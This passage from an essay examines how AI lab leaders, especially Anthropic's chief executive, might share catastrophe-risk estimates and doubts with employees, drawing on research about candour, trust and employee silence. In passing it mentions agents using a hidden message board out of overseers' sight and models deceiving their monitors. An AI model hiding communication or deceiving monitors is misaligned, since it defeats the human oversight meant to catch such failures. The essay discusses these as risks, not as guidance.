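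Every frank talk could therefore stop thousands of shareholders from selling. In July, Anthropic was considering requiring all employees to sell through preset trading plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Employees with such plans fix the amounts, dates and prices of their sales in advance, so what they hear later can't influence those sales. Companies normally use these plans for top executives and some finance and legal staff. 茄子 (2026) reported in *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* that only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and top executives to trade solely this way.

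Anthropic had not decided at that point, but it was seriously considering the idea, partly because it wanted staff to keep sharing information freely after the listing. The plan would leave Amodei free to talk by limiting employees' trading, so employees could no longer choose freely when to sell.

The law affects what leaders can say about facts and intentions more than what they can say about their fears. Investors have known for years that Amodei is worried about catastrophe, and hearing it again is unlikely to move the share price. News that a failed safety test will delay a model by three months could move it. If leaders tell staff about the delay on Monday and investors on Friday, thousands of employees who own shares have valuable information four days before other investors. Telling everyone at the same time solves this, but then most employees can't argue against the decision before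 it is final.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including Slack messages. A company that expects to be sued must keep them, and a judge can punish it for deleting them. The company can usually withhold requests for legal advice, but it can't withhold an ordinary memo just because a lawyer was copied on it.

Regulators can demand documents as well. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

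A lawyer could reasonably tell a chief executive to stop writing down probabilities of disaster. If a model causes serious harm, the victims' lawyers will look for proof that the company knew the danger and released it anyway, and a memo with a 25% estimate would help their case. Executives who sound calmer in public than in their memos also risk a claim that they misled investors. That risk matters for Anthropic because of its prospectus, which Mowshowitz (2026) criticized in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* for downplaying the danger.

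One of Amodei's risk estimates has already become public through court records. In a 2022 internal memo, he put the chance that artificial general intelligence would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30 percent. He added that truly capable AI seemed "more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons". The Washington Post reported on the memo in November 2026, in an article quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

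The disclosure did little obvious harm. Amodei's public figure of 25%, given three years after the memo, is the midpoint of his private range, although he worded the outcome differently. Telling colleagues 25% and the public 1% would have been far more damaging. A leader who fears lawsuits is therefore safest saying roughly the same thing to colleagues and the public.

Avoiding written records also protects leaders less than it seems to. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email, and lawyers still questioned him about it under oath. They can ask about spoken conversations too. A jury would want to know whether the company took a danger seriously, and without a written record the company may struggle to prove that it did.

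### Secrets that are dangerous in themselves

Some research results could hurt people if they leaked. A model might find an unknown flaw in widely used software, or a test might show which steps of making a pathogen the model can explain. Most employees can do their jobs without such details, and each extra person who has them is another target for spies.

Amodei was very cautious about sharing information when he worked at OpenAI. He pushed for reviews of "information hazards", meaning the harm that published research could do, and made many of his team's code repositories and Slack channels private. He wrote memos on a computer with no internet connection and handed colleagues printed copies. These details come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information. Some colleagues resented the secrecy and privately compared his department to a smug priesthood,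 according to 凤凰网's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026), a summary of the same profile.

In a 2023 podcast, he described a more moderate rule for Anthropic, which was to restrict access to the few things that really need protection and be as open as possible about the rest. This is a good rule if leaders restrict only a small amount of information. Labs may now also need to keep some of that information from their own models, since OpenAI's pre-release models can read the company's internal Slack.

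Secrecy also creates safety risks. Before the Hugging Face break-in, one OpenAI team saw agents using a hidden message board, but the people handling security alerts didn't identify it until a month later. No evidence shows that secrecy rules caused the delay, but tighter rules would make similar delays more likely.

Leaders can usually share a result without revealing the method. For example, they can tell all staff that a model gives serious help with biological weapons, and that 12 named people have the details, without explaining how to make such a weapon. They can also share an estimate such as "I think there is a 10% chance this ends in catastrophe", because it contains no dangerous instructions.

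### Weekly changes and anchoring

A leader may also hold back because their risk estimate keeps changing. Staff who hear 10% one week, 15% the next and 8% the week after might learn only that their chief executive is reacting to the news. Amodei makes a related point about public debate in his essay on AI's dangers, writing that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk rose to the top in 2023 and 2024 and that a backlash was inevitable.

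A risk estimate that swings every week is probably a bad one. A sound estimate already takes account of everything the leader expects to learn, so nobody should be able to predict whether it will go up or down next. If the estimate starts at *p*, the squares of all its later changes should therefore add up, on average, to no more than *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, the limit is 0.09. A change of five percentage points every week adds 0.05² = 0.0025 each time, or 0.13 over a year. A leader whose estimate moves this much is likely to be overreacting to each piece of news, and a considered estimate every three months would be better for everyone.

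A more serious worry is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just heard, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

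Unlike a random number, a chief executive's estimate reflects some knowledge of AI, so it is reasonable for employees to move some way towards it. But if he then asks them what they think, their answers will partly reflect his own. Suppose employees would have said 5% on their own, the chief executive has announced 25%, and everyone moves halfway towards him. They will report 15%. He will see that they are much closer to his view than he expected, and may become more confident because of agreement that he created.

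Some evidence suggests that this happens at Anthropic. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos and described a set of beliefs, established by Amodei's essays, memos and talks, that staff treat as "obvious, urgent and righteous". In the profile that 凤凰网 summarised, an employee said that Amodei could see the future. The company's economists once showed him a rough model of how an AI "singularity" might affect the United States. A slow one would add half a percentage point to economic growth, while a fast one would add four points and raise unemployment. Amodei replied that this was about what he had in mind.

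The economists and Amodei may have reached the same answer separately, but he had been describing this future to staff twice a month, so nobody can now tell how independent their work was. Job interviews may also have added to the agreement by selecting people who shared his view before they heard him describe it. Former employees told the Post that Anthropic screened even back-office recruits with a "culture interview".

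If Amodei stopped giving numbers at work, his employees would still know the ones he had given the press. Leaders who want their employees' independent opinions therefore have to ask for them before giving their own, whether at work or in public.

### Which reasons justify silence?

Some of these reasons justify withholding a fact or an estimate, while others only justify telling fewer people.

| Reason | Withhold facts? | Withhold estimates? | Choose a smaller audience? |
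|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Rarely | No, if the public has heard them | Yes, for negotiations |
| Size | No | No | Yes, for the most sensitive matters |
| Securities law | Until investors hear them | Rarely | Yes, or limit trading |
| Litigation | No | No | Yes, for legal advice |
| Security | Yes, for dangerous details | Only if they reveal such a detail | Yes |
| Steadiness | No | Until the leader has thought them through | No |
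| Anchoring | No | Until staff have given their own | No |

Only security can justify keeping a fact from most employees permanently. Most other reasons for withholding information have an end date, and leaders can tell staff what it is. "We'll explain the delay when the market closes on Thursday" is annoying but not deceptive. Leaders who can't say roughly what kind of thing they are withholding, or when they expect to share it, should be suspicious of their own reasons.

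The table omits embarrassment because it doesn't justify saying less, but leaders can use any of the listed reasons to hide it. For example, employees can't easily check whether a lawyer advised silence. An outside reviewer who sees the restricted material could confirm to staff that the restriction is genuine without revealing the material's contents.

### Ways to say more

The simplest middle course is to give a probability range for a specific event, with a time limit and a reason. A leader might say, "I think there is a 5 to 20% chance that we lose control of an AI system in the next ten years, mainly because I don't trust our monitoring on models that can hide their reasoning." If this leaks, it won't make much of a news story, especially if the leader has already published it. An employee who works on monitoring can also dispute the reason, and the leader can then check whether the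 employee is right.

Leaders can also collect anonymous estimates from staff before giving their own, and then publish all of them. This reduces anchoring and shows an employee with an unusual view how many colleagues share it. Some leaders will still fear that a wide range makes them look weak. Researchers have tested whether it does, in experiments on how people judge experts who admit they are unsure.

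Leaders can also take the more demanding course of saying in advance what would change their minds. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's safety method has a serious flaw, and plans a test for it. The test would catch a model deceiving its monitors 60% of the time if the flaw exists, and would raise a false alarm 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of an alarm is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24%. An alarm should raise the leader's estimate to 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%, and no alarm should lower it to 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5%.

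The leader can give staff all these numbers before the test, along with what the company will do at 25%. Employees can then argue about the 60% and the 20% before the result gives anyone a reason to fudge them. When the result arrives, they can check whether the leader's estimate moved as promised. If the alarm sounds and the leader still says 10%, employees are entitled to ask why.

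## What happens when a leader admits to being unsure?

A leader who gives staff a range such as "5 to 20%" admits uncertainty about something that matters a great deal to them. Staff could respect the honesty, or they could conclude that nobody is in control. Researchers have tested how factory workers, management teams, news readers and people predicting baseball games react to such admissions. Most of the results are reassuring, but nobody in these studies had anything worse to fear than losing a job.

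### A merger at two plants

In 1991, the management researchers David Schweiger and Angelo DeNisi published a field experiment on employees whose company had just announced a merger. Employees at one plant received a "realistic merger preview", which gave them frank information about what was coming through newsletters, a telephone hotline and meetings with managers, while those at another plant received limited information. Kippenberger (1998), in *Benefits of internal communication*, describes what appears to be the same merger, between two large light manufacturers. The companies planned to combine some product lines and cut redundant staff, so employees had good reason to worry.

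Schweiger and DeNisi collected data four times and found that the preview reduced the merger's harmful effects on employees, with the benefit lasting until the study ended. On some measures, employees returned to about where they had been before the announcement, so frank information helped beyond the first shock. *How does being acquired change the game*, a guide from a merger consultancy, summarises the result as "far more stable levels of commitment, satisfaction, trust, and performance". The consultancy has a commercial interest in this finding, but its summary fits the experiment's results.

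The experiment's main weakness is that it compared only two plants. If the preview did nothing and employees at one plant coped better for other reasons, the plant that received the preview would still have done better half the time. Measurements from before the announcement can show whether employees at one plant were happier to begin with, but not whether their manager was better at handling bad news. The preview also combined facts, attention from managers and a chance to ask questions, so nobody can tell from the results how much of the benefit came from managers admitting what they didn't know.

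Later studies of mergers had similar findings but weaker designs. Kramer, Dougherty and Pierce (2004), in *Managing Uncertainty during a Corporate Acquisition*, surveyed pilots three times while another airline took over theirs. Communication helped reduce the pilots' uncertainty and predicted how they felt. However, 140 pilots answered the first survey and only 104 answered the last, and the unhappiest may have stopped answering.

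Another longitudinal study, *The impact of change process and context on change reactions and turnover*, found that employees' anxiety fell as they attended more information sessions. Those who rated the information highly were also less anxious and more committed to the change, though calm employees may simply give higher ratings. Employees who thought the company had handled earlier changes badly were less committed to this one. If a lab has dropped promises or revised its account of an incident, its employees may therefore respond less favorably to their leaders' candor than the merger research implies.

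La Beur (2001), in *Communications effect on employee anxiety and loyalty during a merger*, gave 119 students imaginary merger announcements that varied in source and detail. La Beur predicted that an accurate source would reduce anxiety and that detail would preserve loyalty, but the data supported neither prediction. Because the students' own jobs were not at stake, this is only weak evidence against the field experiment.

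Telling employees more can also backfire if leaders promise too much. *Impact of hospital mergers on staff job satisfaction* followed staff from years before their hospitals merged. Consultations about the expected benefits kept satisfaction above its earlier level for two years. Satisfaction fell while the regulator decided whether to allow the merger, and rose again when the regulator approved it. Soon after the merger, staff entered a stage of "shock", because the better services and career prospects they had heard about did not appear. Angwin, Mellahi and colleagues (2014) write that merger researchers have a rule of thumb that more communication is better, but stress that different types of communication may have quite different effects on commitment.

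### Does a range cost trust?

Experiments on public statistics can isolate the effect of admitting doubt, because researchers can give everyone the same number and vary only what they say about its uncertainty. The merger studies can't separate that effect from the effect of sharing information in general.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five such experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

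On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 respectively, so the range didn't reduce trust in them, and the vague sentence reduced it a little.

The researchers then pooled the first four experiments. The table shows the effect of each format, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing about uncertainty.

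| Measure | Numerical range | Sentence in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.21 is small. If trust follows a bell curve, about 58% of the people who read no caveat trusted the source more than the average person who read the sentence did. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

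The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment. Some readers saw a rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians as much as the other readers did.

Apart from being numerical, the range also showed people how wrong the estimate could be. Readers told only "somewhat higher or lower" were left to imagine the worst, and they did rate the number as much more uncertain. Staff who read Anthropic's February verdict on new weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", likewise know that the company could be wrong, but not by how much.

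Adding only the word "estimated" did not make participants see a number as uncertain, so a leader who relies on it conveys little doubt. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range did not change how uncertain the number seemed, perhaps because readers did not know how wide a range for unemployment normally is. A leader who widens a range from "5 to 20%" to "1 to 40%" may need to say that the new range is unusually wide.

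In its *Paper Summary* of the research, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concluded that expressing uncertainty in numbers "when talking to the public is fine". That is a fair summary for statistics like the unemployment figure, which described something that had already happened and had a range of only about 5% on either side of the estimate. But a "5 to 20%" chance of catastrophe concerns the future, and the top of that range is four times the bottom. According to the paper itself, people are generally averse to uncertainty when they make decisions about the future.

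### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Leaders easily confuse saying that an outcome is uncertain with saying that they themselves are unsure. Psychologists have used advisers' sports predictions to separate these two admissions.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 people. In most of them, participants received advice and predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games. The researchers took the advice from betting markets, so it was always good, but they varied how the adviser phrased it. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

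The comparison was with a flat prediction that the Chicago Cubs would win.

| What the adviser said | Rating compared with the flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think…" the Cubs will win | Worse |
| The Cubs will "probably" win | Worse |
| "I am 57% confident" that they will win | About the same |
| "There is a 57% chance" that they will win | Better |
| They are "more likely" to win | No worse |

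In two of the studies, people chose between an adviser who gave a flat prediction and one who gave approximate odds. More than four in five chose the adviser who gave odds, whether that was the second adviser (82.4%) or the first (83.8%).

These figures appear in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an economist who makes population projections for local councils. The economist had assumed that planners wanted a single number, but came to think that people prefer "advisors who are certain about their uncertainty". The economist also asks why anyone would prefer advice that is 95% certain to advice that is 100% certain. A likely answer is that nobody can be sure of a baseball result, so a prediction made with complete certainty sounds naive.

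In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people an adviser's numerical forecasts with or without a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. In all but one study, people preferred the adviser's forecast to their own more often when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

If these results apply at work, a leader will lose more respect by saying "I'm really not sure, but maybe 10%" than by saying "I think the chance is about 10%, and it could be anywhere from 5 to 20%", even though the second statement expresses more doubt. Something similar happened to Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI at the New York City Council, where the speaker dismissed an answer that opened with "I don't know".

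The advice may not hold for every kind of uncertainty. The participants could reasonably take "I am not sure" as a sign that this adviser knew less than other people, since many people know a lot about baseball. In a talk on forecasting, Rude (2023) suggested that mixed findings about experts' credibility might depend on which kind of uncertainty listeners perceive. People may forgive an expert for not knowing what chance will decide, but trust them less for not knowing something they could have found out. AI risk involves both kinds. A chief executive can't know whether a future model will deceive its makers, but could find out whether last week's test was a false alarm, so "I don't know" is a poor answer to the second question.

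### Leaders who share criticism

A leader has to keep working with the same people after admitting to being unsure, whereas an adviser in an experiment makes one prediction and leaves. The leader's admission may also affect whether employees admit anything themselves.

*Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2021) compares two ways for a leader to be open about weaknesses: asking the team for criticism, and telling the team about criticism the leader has already received. The first study looked at chief executives who were already doing one or both. Each habit independently predicted higher ratings by board members of the top management team's psychological safety (the shared belief that people can speak up without punishment).

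This could simply mean that leaders are more open when their teams are already relaxed. So in a second study, the researchers randomly assigned leaders either to share criticism they had received or to ask their teams for criticism. A year later, psychological safety had improved in the teams whose leaders had shared criticism. Asking for it had no lasting effect.

Interviews two years after the experiment suggested why sharing criticism of themselves had a more lasting effect for leaders than asking employees for it. Beasley explains in *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?* that asking worked at first, but most leaders then became defensive about what they heard or did nothing with it. Leaders who had shared criticism had made a public commitment and found it awkward to back out. Their employees began to talk about their own weaknesses in return, which gave the leaders more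 useful criticism to act on. These leaders did not lose their reputation for competence.

Anthropic's custom of arguing with Dario Amodei in his Slack notebook is closer to asking for criticism than to sharing criticism he has already received. By this account, it will encourage people only as long as Amodei takes objections well and sometimes acts on them. A chief executive who wanted to share criticism could take an outside safety review, such as one of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and read its most embarrassing paragraph aloud at a company meeting, then tell staff which parts were right and what will change.

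Leaders who admit to doubt about a catastrophe can't show the same kind of progress as leaders who admit to a personal fault. A leader can fix a habit of interrupting people and report back in a month, but nobody can promise to be less uncertain about extinction by then.

*Leading with Vulnerability* (Perez, 2024), a dissertation based on several studies, found that followers felt safer with leaders who shared past mistakes and shortcomings, and thought them more competent. Perez also predicted that these leaders' teams would perform better, but did not find that they did. Employees may like an open leader without doing better work, which at a lab would include spotting more problems.

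Another dissertation, Choi's *Peeling back the onion*, studied leaders who told followers about their achievements, at work and outside it. Followers trusted these leaders more and felt more obliged to them, and in turn worked better and helped them more. So part of the benefit of admitting weakness may come from a leader talking openly, whatever the subject. A study would have to compare leaders who disclose doubts with leaders who disclose successes to find out how much admitting doubt adds.

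### How admitted doubt could help or harm

The merger research suggests that candour helps by displacing rumours. According to a research summary from the University of Kentucky, employees who heard nothing picked up unfounded rumours and imagined every possible change to their jobs, and the more they worried, the more likely they were to leave. *Is Communication Always Helpful* cites Schweiger and DeNisi for the view that the uncertainty is even more stressful than the change itself.

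The Kentucky researchers did not think town halls were enough. They recommended that all managers meet with their subordinates to discuss what the merger meant for their jobs, then ask those subordinates to do the same with their own. Amodei prefers to address the whole company at once. Each approach can suit different questions, because only Amodei can explain how worried he is, but an engineer's own manager is more likely to know whether a paused experiment will restart.

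Admitting doubt can also signal honesty, since a leader who only wanted to calm people would usually avoid it. Suppose staff think a leader is equally likely to be honest or self-serving. If honest leaders admit doubt 80% of the time and self-serving ones 20%, an admission should raise the staff's confidence that this leader is honest from 50% to 80%. But if self-serving leaders learn that admitting doubt earns trust, and start doing it 60% of the time, an admission raises that confidence only to 57%. At an AI lab, the signal may already be weak for anyone who believes that alarm is good for business, since self-serving leaders would then have a reason to admit doubt.

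The feedback experiment suggests a third benefit, which is that a leader's admission gives employees permission to voice their own doubts. If the chief executive says in a meeting that the company's monitoring might not catch a deceptive model, a junior researcher who has been wondering the same thing no longer has to be the first to bring it up. This may be the most useful effect at a lab, where researchers often see problems before their leaders do.

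The main harm from admitting uncertainty is lost confidence in the leader. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes a "confidence heuristic", in which listeners find confidence persuasive because people tend to be confident when they know they are right. This shortcut is sensible when speakers are honest and some know more than others, but it also means a leader who sounds unsure can lose an argument to a colleague who sounds certain and is wrong.

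Leaders who have good reasons to be unsure may get little credit for it. *Psychological and Behavioral Consequences of Confidence in Knowledge* analysed more than 10,000 responses to open questions about the consequences of confidence. People hardly distinguished between low confidence and underconfidence and viewed both negatively, even though low confidence is right for someone who doesn't know. The general public did distinguish high confidence, which they liked, from overconfidence, which they disliked. Researchers who study judgment distinguished less sharply between the two.

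### Would this work at an AI lab?

Most of the listeners in these studies had no stake in the answer beyond a small payment, and the speaker had no power over the outcome. Unlike an adviser who gives the Cubs a 57% chance of winning, the chief executive of a lab can change the outcome by stopping the model's training. If a bus driver announced a 10% chance that the brakes would fail and then drove off, passengers would want to know why. Similarly, a lab leader who gives a risk estimate without a reason for carrying on could damage trust, however well the estimate is worded.

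The merger experiment is closer in this respect, because managers were warning employees about something management itself had chosen to do. But employees in a merger find out within months or a few years whether they still have jobs, and hospital staff cheered up as soon as the regulator decided. Lab employees may have to live with a "10%" estimate for a decade. No study here followed people for that long under an unresolved threat, so the merger findings are weak evidence that candour would keep lab employees' anxiety down.

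Leaders who admit to being unsure probably make a better impression on expert staff. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did badly took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise. Unless the situation seemed predictable, people who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert. This held for financial advice, product performance and sports. AI researchers would presumably do well on such puzzles, so a leader who tells them that everything is under control may make a worse impression than one who admits some doubt.

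The same study found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Some could even improve their standing by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it more. A lab leader who is 90% sure about next year's model abilities, 60% sure about a release date and openly unsure about the chance of an AI takeover will probably sound better informed than one who calls every risk "low". Experts will also ask how the leader arrived at each figure, and a range given without reasoning won't impress them for long.

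The hardest problem to get around is that staff may never learn which leader's judgment was good. A catastrophe may leave nobody to compare their forecasts, and a safe outcome may reveal little about them. Suppose one leader puts the chance of catastrophe over ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The first has given a safe decade a 90% chance and the second has given it 99%. If the decade passes safely, an employee who initially found them equally credible should now favour the second by only 52% to 48%.

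When people don't learn whether advice was right, they have to judge the adviser in other ways, and a natural one is whether the adviser agrees with them. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) describes "predictable distortions in trust" when people get no feedback and their errors are correlated, as they often are among people who know one another. Suppose an employee gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right. A leader who gets 80% right and makes unrelated mistakes will agree with the employee 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A leader who gets 70% right but makes the same mistakes as the employee will agree every time. An employee who judges by agreement will trust the worse leader more, and could discover the mistake only by learning the correct answers.

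Labs hire people who have read the same essays and worked at the same few companies, so leaders and staff could easily share the same mistakes. Staff may welcome a leader's doubts simply because they already have them. Leaders can partly address this by also making forecasts that staff can check within weeks or months, such as the result of a planned test or the number of security alerts in a quarter. A leader whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time has earned some trust, though predicting next month's test results well doesn't guarantee good judgment about whether AI will cause a global catastrophe.

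## What decides whether an employee raises a concern?

The experiments on leaders who shared criticism of themselves suggested that employees may find it easier to admit a worry after their leader has admitted one. But employees still have to decide whether to raise it. The economist Albert Hirschman gave researchers a way to think about that decision in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*.

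Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members and customers can either leave ("exit") or speak up ("voice"). Loyal people wait longer before leaving, so they have more time to argue. If leaving is easy, fewer people will bother with an unpleasant argument, and those who care most about quality may be the first to go. But managers have more reason to listen to someone who could easily leave. A senior AI researcher with offers from two rival labs risks little by being blunt with the chief executive, but might also take one of the offers.

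Dissatisfied employees often don't speak up, as Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) note in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and many don't leave either. The paper compares deciding whether to speak up to making an informal calculation of what might happen afterward.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and a 20% chance that reporting it would get it fixed. Speaking up then has a 2% chance of preventing the harm (0.1 × 0.2). If the harm is a catastrophe, even a 2% chance of preventing it is a huge benefit to the world, but the engineer gets only a tiny share of that benefit and alone faces the consequences of annoying the boss. Fear can also distort the calculation, because frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear.

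### How a company goes quiet

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken imagine a company whose chief executive is wearing no clothes. The employees all see this and whisper about it in private. Some of them compliment the outfit, and the chief executive dismisses the few who give him strange looks.

Their 2000 theory of organisational silence explains how this can happen without anyone ordering it. Some managers dislike bad news, or believe that they know best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They keep decisions to themselves and react badly to objections. Employees notice this and compare stories, until most of them believe that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. New recruits learn the same lesson from their colleagues. The managers then hear few objections and assume that few employees disagree with them.

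Employees may keep reassuring opinions to themselves as well as alarming ones. At a lab where most people fear a catastrophe, saying "I'm worried" is easy, and an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated may stay quiet. Leaders there could hear a lot of concern and overestimate how many of their staff share it.

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries about what they keep to themselves at work and why. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), and one in five had kept quiet about ethics or fairness.

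Most gave more than one reason for their silence.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Too junior, new or inexperienced | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A company structure or culture closed to criticism | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
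| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

More people worried about their reputation than about punishment. Interviewees thought that colleagues would trust a "troublemaker" less, leave them out of discussions and cooperate only grudgingly. Eventually the troublemaker would be unable to do the job well, and managers would have a real reason to complain. A company policy against retaliation can stop a manager from firing someone, but it can't do much about colleagues who exclude them.

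The interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university who had volunteered for a study about speaking up, so the percentages are only a rough guide to other workplaces. The 85% also includes anyone who had kept quiet "at least once", even someone who had raised 19 concerns and withheld one. The interviews are better evidence of why people stay silent than of how often they do.

### What managers can change

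In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found that members of teams with more psychological safety were more willing to ask for help and discuss mistakes, and that this behaviour was linked to better performance. She had earlier found that better-led hospital nursing units reported more medication errors, probably because their nurses were less afraid to report them. Likewise, a lab team that reports a lot of strange model behaviour may be the team that is looking hardest for it. A manager who counts reports against the team will probably get fewer of them without any reduction in the strange behaviour.

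For their 2007 paper *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, James Detert and Ethan Burris studied which management habits encourage employees to speak up, using data from 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open, meaning interested in their ideas and willing to act on them. Openness predicted speaking up more consistently than inspiring leadership did, and it seemed to work by making employees feel safe. The link was strongest among the best performers. However, employees who like their manager may both rate the manager as open and speak more freely, so these data can't show how much more employees would speak up if their manager became more open.

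A later set of three studies surveyed healthcare workers and employees in many other industries, and included a laboratory experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers found that feeling powerless is one of the root causes of silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* adds that powerlessness mattered much less when employees thought their supervisor was open to input. This is encouraging for labs, since a chief executive can't give a new hire much power but can show that they listen to new hires.

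Burris found in 2012 that employees also have good reasons to be careful. In three studies, managers rated people who challenged existing practice as poorer performers than people who spoke up in support of it, and were less likely to back the challengers' ideas. The managers also saw them as less loyal and more threatening. A manager can sincerely invite concerns and still give lower ratings to the employees who raise them.

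*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022) reviewed 158 papers published between 2014 and 2021. It followed Morrison's 2014 review, which, according to a summary, noted that psychological safety is more closely linked to raising problems than to offering suggestions. Staff at a lab may therefore suggest plenty of new products but still be afraid to criticise a safety test.

Apathy or a sense of futility may stop more employees from raising concerns than fear does. SIOP, a professional society for organisational psychologists, cites some evidence from 2022 that apathy is more common than fear. In the 2003 interviews, too, slightly more people mentioned futility than punishment. A promise of protection will reassure someone who is afraid, but someone who thinks nothing will change needs to see a concern lead to a delayed release or a repeated test. When leaders go ahead despite a concern,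 they can at least tell the person who raised it what they checked and why they decided to proceed.

### Unspoken rules

Employees may also keep quiet because of beliefs about speaking up that they take for granted. Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined such beliefs in four studies, reported in *Implicit Voice Theories*. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that these beliefs made employees reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company.

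*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary, lists five beliefs employees hold about speaking up. They assume that bosses identify with the way things are and will take criticism of it personally. They think they need solid data or a solution before they say anything, and that they mustn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others. They also expect speaking up to hurt their careers. By taking these beliefs into account, the researchers could explain silence considerably better than they could with other factors alone.

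People who follow these rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers as writing that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". People can learn such rules at school, at home or in earlier jobs, so employees may follow them even if their lab's leader has never punished anyone. The leader would have to contradict each rule explicitly, for example by saying, "You can email me about a safety problem without copying in your manager, and you don't need a solution."

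### Fear at Nokia

At the end of 2007, Nokia made about half of the smartphones sold worldwide. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third, and it still had no phone to match Apple's iPhone. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) investigates why, using 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts.

Nokia's top managers knew the iPhone was coming. One manager recalled that the company had good specifications for it about a year in advance, and that the chief executive asked subordinates to do something about Nokia's lack of touch screens. But top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and middle managers feared top managers and one another. Several interviewees described Nokia's chairman, who had run the company until 2006, shouting at people in front of their colleagues.

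Nokia's top managers feared competitors, so they demanded faster work. Middle managers promised deadlines that they privately thought impossible, then hid the delays. One remembered a supervisor asking for the points on a chart to be moved to make progress look better. Units that expected to be late waited for another unit to admit a delay first. A top manager recalled that products came out a year or two late, but people always said they were a month or two away. Because release always seemed close, Nokia never started improvements that would have taken six months.

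Top managers also pressed for speed without fully revealing how serious the outside threat was. One said he couldn't publicly admit that Nokia's main operating system was no good, because he feared for its sales and thought the organisation "had to have faith in it". Many middle managers therefore thought that the iPhone was a poor phone and that Nokia was doing fine, so they had little reason to start a frightening argument about a delay that didn't seem to matter much.

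The middle managers thus stayed silent partly because they had been shielded. Lab leaders could cause the same silence if they softened their risk judgments to keep staff calm while still pushing them to beat a rival. An engineer who thinks the danger is remote will be less willing to risk an argument over one odd test result.

Some middle managers at Nokia did object. One software leader who had already earned millions was known for confronting his superiors, but they ignored him. Top managers preferred people with a "can-do" attitude, and another manager said his responsibilities shrank after he gave realistic answers. When subordinates' forecasts differed, top managers tended to choose the most pleasant one.

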